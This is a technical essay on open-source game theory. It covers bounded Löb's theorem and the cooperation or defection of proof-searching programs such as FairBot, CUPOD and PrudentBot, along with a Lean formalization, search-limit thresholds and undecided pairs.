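*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves property 3 for a specific system, and the proof assistant Lean checked the proof. The system is PA with two additional constants for the moves "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom that one is 0 and the other is 1. It does not use abbreviations. A proof is a tree with a finite set of formulas at each node, and its length is the total number of symbols at all the nodes, including repetitions.

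For this system, Duclaux and colleagues show that if φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then □_n φ has a proof whose length is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in n. They also show that the system itself proves this implication, by showing that the implication holds in every model of the system and so has a proof by Gödel's completeness theorem. Non-standard models therefore matter here, because the bound must also hold for the infinitely long "proofs" they contain.

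The formalization has about 159,000 lines. An earlier part of 23,000 lines defines the system and, assuming property 3, proves the bounded Löb theorem and that two bounded FairBots cooperate. Another 96,000 lines prove bounded inner necessitation, which removes that assumption. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, while the researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements. Lean checks every step, and the proofs use only its three standard axioms, so a reader has to check only the definitions and statements to trust the results.

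The degree of 16 is an upper bound far above the linear growth that Critch expected, but the theorem doesn't need a better one. The argument applies the polynomial to proof lengths that are a power of log k, and the result is still a power of log k. For instance, if g(k) = (log k)² and E(n) = n^16, then E(g(k)) = (log k)^32, which is less than k for every k above 2^256. Larger coefficients in the polynomial would only raise that threshold.

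### How large must k be?

None of this gives a value for k̂, and Levine asks how large k must be. Levine also points to a condition missing from Critch's statement of the theorem. Steps 2, 3 and 5 of the proof compare the growth of several functions inside T, so T must be able to prove that f(k) eventually exceeds the other functions, and it isn't enough for this to be true. Levine calls this provability condition *internal domination*.

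Without this condition the theorem is false. Let p(k) be "no number up to k codes a proof of a contradiction in T", and let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 otherwise. If T is consistent, f(k) always equals k, so f grows fast enough for any polynomial E. T also proves that □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for all k, because if p(k) is false, f(k) is 0, and no proof has 0 symbols. The theorem would then imply that, for some k̂, T proves that p(k) holds for all k > k̂. T would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

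The gap does not matter for two bounded FairBots if E is an explicit polynomial, because f(k) is k and PA can prove that a given power of log k is less than k for all sufficiently large k.

The size of k̂ depends mainly on E and on N, the length of the proof up to step 4. Step 5 requires g(k) to exceed about 2N + log k, and steps 2 and 3 require k to exceed E(g(k)), so the argument works once k is somewhat larger than E(2N). If, for illustration, N is a million symbols, the threshold is about 20 million for E(n) = 10n, 4 × 10^12 for E(n) = n², and 10^101 for E(n) = n^16. The exponent therefore greatly affects the size of k̂, though it hardly affects whether k̂ exists.

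Duclaux and colleagues do not compute k̂ either. They use the completeness theorem to show that the premise of the bounded Löb theorem has a proof, but completeness gives no bound on that proof's length.

Levine poses the general question as an open problem about the ordinary, unbounded □. If T proves □φ → φ in k symbols, how many symbols does the shortest proof of φ need, as a function of k and the length of φ? Levine asks first for a polynomial upper bound with explicit constants in one standard system, then for an explicit k̂ for two FairBots in a specific system and coding. As a first step, Levine suggests running a bounded proof search in a weak system for pairs of actual programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. This could indicate whether the threshold grows polynomially with the programs' length.

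## Which bounded programs cooperate, and which cases remain undecided

### Two copies of FairBot

By Critch's theorem, two copies of FairBot_k cooperate for every k above the threshold k̂, because a proof of at most k symbols that they cooperate would make both cooperate.

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two such programs would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% predicted that the search would run out and the programs would defect. Most of them expected an infinite regress, in which each program has to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on.

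The theorem does not depend on the order in which a program checks the texts. Checking them alphabetically takes exponential time, but if both programs try the proof of their cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues therefore conjecture that an ordinary computer could run the game with a smarter search. But against an opponent that defects, FairBot_k has to rule out every text of up to k symbols.

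FairBot_k is unexploitable at every k. As with the unbounded FairBot, this follows from the soundness of T. If the opponent always halts, the consistency of T is enough, because if the opponent defected, a trace of its run would give a proof in T that it defected, contradicting the proof of cooperation that FairBot_k found. So no opponent can get the payoff of 3 against FairBot_k, and for k above k̂ two copies form a program equilibrium.

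### Different programs with different limits

Two FairBots with very different limits can fail to cooperate. Suppose the first has limit m, and the second has a limit n with more than m digits and no pattern. The statement that the second program cooperates contains n, so the statement alone is longer than m symbols. The first program therefore can't find a proof of it, and both programs defect.

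Critch solves this by letting the limit grow with the length of the opponent's code. If that code has ℓ symbols, the program searches for proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) symbols, where G is an increasing function. A program A_k is *G-fair* if T proves that A_k cooperates whenever "the opponent cooperates with A_k" has a proof within this limit. A G-fair program may also cooperate in other cases.

The theorem states that two G-fair programs A_m and B_n cooperate once m and n both exceed some threshold, provided that G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ). The function f(k) must grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c, but more slowly than k. If E is linear, f(k) = (log k)² and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² suffice, so an opponent with 1,000 symbols of code adds 7 million symbols to the limit. If E is a polynomial of degree 16, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ^17 suffices, and the same opponent adds 7 × 10^51 symbols.

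The proof takes p(k) to be "A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m and n above k". Suppose p(k) has a proof of f(k) symbols. Substituting particular values of m and n gives a proof that A_m and B_n cooperate, with about 4f(k) + 2 log m + log n symbols. The code of A_m contains m, so it is longer than log m. This makes B_n's search limit greater than n + 6f(m) symbols, which is enough to find the proof. The same holds for A_m, so both programs cooperate. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k), and the parametric theorem then completes the proof.

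This proof has two small gaps. It requires that f(k) ≤ f(m) whenever k < m and that each program write out its limit in digits, but the theorem states neither condition. Levine mentions a "repaired cooperation argument" for two FairBots but doesn't explain the repair, so it may address a different problem.

### When the same logic leads to defection

Löb's theorem applies equally to "defect" and "cooperate". *CUPOD* ("cooperate unless proof of defection") looks for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against DefectBot, which always defects, CUPOD with k = 10 cooperates because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With k = 10^9, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

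Two copies of CUPOD_k defect against each other for large k, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot. If T is sound, CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it. The proof of mutual defection is the one for FairBot's mutual cooperation, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". If "CUPOD_k defects against CUPOD_k" has a short proof, both copies find a proof and defect, which makes the sentence true.

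Critch and colleagues argue that two institutions, such as companies, that cooperate only because neither can predict the other may start to defect once they open their internal rules and understand each other. They therefore recommend that institutions adopt FairBot's policy before opening up. The comparison between institutions and programs is loose, since the theorem assumes exact knowledge of the code and an exhaustive search.

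Such arguments are easy to get wrong. *DIMCID* defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues called it an easy exercise to show that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k DIMCID defects against every program. The conditional is true whenever DIMCID doesn't cooperate, so a proof that DIMCID defects needs only a little more to prove the conditional. A short proof that it defects would therefore make it defect, and the bounded Löb theorem implies that such a proof exists.

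### FairBot against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot_k defects against CUPOD_k while CUPOD_k cooperates, but could not prove it. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the code of either program gives the code of the other, but doesn't change the proof checker. If T represents "cooperate" as 0 and "defect" as 1, a proof about one move may be longer than the corresponding proof about the other, so one program's search could succeed while the other's fails.

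In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, the axiom about the two constants for the moves leaves open which of them is 0. Exchanging the constants throughout a proof therefore gives another proof of the same length. The system also names programs in such a way that the exchange turns the name of FairBot_k into the name of CUPOD_k. The outcome then follows in four steps:

1. FairBot_k looks for a proof of "CUPOD_k cooperates with FairBot_k".
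2. The exchange turns this sentence into "FairBot_k defects against CUPOD_k", which is what CUPOD_k tries to prove. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, FairBot_k would cooperate and CUPOD_k would defect. FairBot_k would then have found a proof of a false sentence, which is impossible because T is sound.
4. So both searches fail, FairBot_k defects, and CUPOD_k cooperates.

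This result holds for every k because the argument doesn't require estimating the length of any proof. The result also means that FairBot_k defects against a program that cooperates with it. The sentence "CUPOD_k cooperates with FairBot_k" is true but has no proof of at most k symbols.

### Proving that a search failed

CUPOD_k cooperates here only because its search fails, so FairBot_k would have to find a proof that the search fails. T can always prove this by checking every text in the search, but that proof is far longer than k symbols.

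Some true statements about what a program does have no proof within the program's search limit. Consider a program that, like R in Slepnev's proof, does the opposite of what it proves. It cooperates with its copy if it finds a proof in T of at most k symbols that it defects, and otherwise it defects. If T is sound, no such proof exists, because the program would find it and cooperate, making the proved statement false. The search therefore fails, and the program defects.

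In other cases, the question is closely related to how long a proof of Con(n) must be. Duclaux and colleagues consider an opponent that defects if it proves that the other program's text is identical to that of CUPOD_k, and otherwise cooperates. This opponent cooperates with FairBot_k. For FairBot_k to cooperate as well, T must prove in at most k symbols that the opponent's search fails. If T had a contradiction of slightly fewer than k symbols, it would also have a proof that the two texts are identical, short enough for the search to find, even though the texts differ. A proof that the search fails can therefore be extended to a proof of Con(n), where n is smaller than k by at most a multiple of log k. The extended proof is longer than k symbols by at most a multiple of (log k)².

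Duclaux and colleagues use the term *bounded consistency problem* for the question of whether T can prove Con(n) in about n symbols. To their knowledge, it is open. Pudlák's bounds don't settle it because the lower bounds are less than n, and the upper bound for PA, on which Duclaux and colleagues base their system, is only polynomial. Even for theories with finitely many axioms, where the upper bound is a constant times n, the answer depends on the size of that constant. The answer may therefore differ between formal systems.

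Duclaux and colleagues prove that if T has no proof of Con(n) in about n symbols, FairBot_k finds no proof and defects. They don't prove the converse, because even if T has a proof that short, the proof that FairBot_k needs might be a few symbols too long.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although it would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed *PrudentBot*, which cooperates if it proves both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

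When proofs have no length limit, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy. Its second test is whether the opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot does, but T can't prove this, because a consistent T never proves that a sentence lacks a proof in T. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in a stronger system, T plus the axiom "T is consistent", which Barasz and colleagues call PA+1 when T is PA. This system can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because T proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof in T that DefectBot cooperates would make T inconsistent.

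Barasz and colleagues expected their results to hold for large enough search limits as well. In 2022 Critch and colleagues were still unsure whether existing logic could prove this for all of these programs, and they listed a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues define PrudentBot_k, which looks for both proofs in T itself, each at most k symbols long. The table shows the outcomes for large k, with the move of the program on the left first (C for cooperate, D for defect). Where there are two outcomes, the first occurs if the required proof doesn't fit into k symbols, and the second if it does.

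| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot_k | CUPOD_k | PrudentBot_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot_k** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | D, D or C, C |
| **CUPOD_k** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | C, D or D, D |
| **PrudentBot_k** | D, C | D, D | D, D or C, C | D, C or D, D | D, D or C, C |

PrudentBot_k defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To cooperate with a copy of itself, it must prove in at most k symbols that this search fails, which again reduces to proving Con(n) in about n symbols.

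A bounded program can carry out its second search in T plus "T is consistent", although Duclaux and colleagues write that programs with limited proofs have no stronger system to move to, only a larger limit. That system proves for all k at once that such a PrudentBot_k defects against DefectBot, so the proof for one k takes only a constant number of symbols plus about log k. T can verify that this proof exists. T therefore proves that if "PrudentBot_k cooperates with its copy" has a proof of at most k symbols, the sentence is true. By Critch's theorem, PrudentBot_k and its copy then cooperate for large k. The outcome is therefore open only for the version that uses T and the limit k for both searches.

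### The count of decided pairs

Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to check the outcomes for twelve programs, including FairBot and CUPOD but not PrudentBot. There are 78 pairs, counting each program against itself. They decided 69 of these and showed that the other 9 depend on whether a proof fits within the limit.

Four of the nine pairs involve FairBot. The other five involve *CIMCIC*, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Both programs cooperate only after finding a proof, and in these pairs that proof would yield a short proof of Con(n). CIMCIC against CUPOD depends on two such proofs and has three possible outcomes. The outcome is undecided for an even larger share of PrudentBot_k's opponents, 6 of the 14 that Duclaux and colleagues consider, including itself.

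The undecided pairs make only a small difference in a simulation with eight of the programs, in which programs spread if they earn more than average. If the required proofs don't fit within the programs' search limits, all 1,000 simulated populations end in full cooperation. If they do fit, 959 populations reach full cooperation, and the other 41 are still defecting when the simulation ends. Adding one program that defects only against FairBot and another that defects only against CUPOD lowers the share reaching full cooperation from 100% to 97.5% when the proofs don't fit.

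### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

*Payor's lemma*, named after James Payor, states that if T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x. To use it with limited searches, let x be "both programs cooperate", and let each program cooperate if it finds a proof of □_k x → x with at most 2k symbols. The programs thus search for longer proofs than the ones that the sentence is about:

1. Suppose x has a proof of at most k symbols. A few more lines turn it into a proof of □_k x → x, because a true sentence follows from any premise. For large k this proof has at most 2k symbols.
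2. Both programs then find a proof of □_k x → x and cooperate, so x is true.
3. T can carry out steps 1 and 2 for all k at once, and so proves □_k x → x. For one particular k, the proof takes a constant number of symbols plus about log k.
4. This is the sentence that both programs try to prove. For large k the proof fits, so they cooperate.

This argument needs neither the sentence ψ(k) from Critch's proof nor bounded inner necessitation, so the threshold for k doesn't depend on how fast E grows.

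But soundness no longer protects the program from exploitation. Against DefectBot, x is false, but □_k x → x is still true because x has no proof. T has a short proof of this implication if it has a short proof of Con(n) for some n slightly above k. If the resulting proof has at most 2k symbols, the program cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0. Pudlák's bounds don't rule this out.

Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other, without using proofs. Levine describes an approach in which a program has a small probability ε of acting without simulating its opponent. Suppose it cooperates in that case, and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the resulting move. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations ends in cooperation after 1/ε levels on average, and every level above copies that move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) characterize the equilibria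 that simulation-based programs can reach.

These programs need no formal system and no large threshold, but they are slightly exploitable. With the payoffs used here, DefectBot averages 1 + 2ε against them instead of 1. Critch and colleagues report Oesterheld's argument that simulation takes less computation than proof search, and reply that a program can save most of the search by trying promising proofs first. Simulation time also depends on the opponent, since simulating FairBot_k takes at least as long as FairBot_k's own search.
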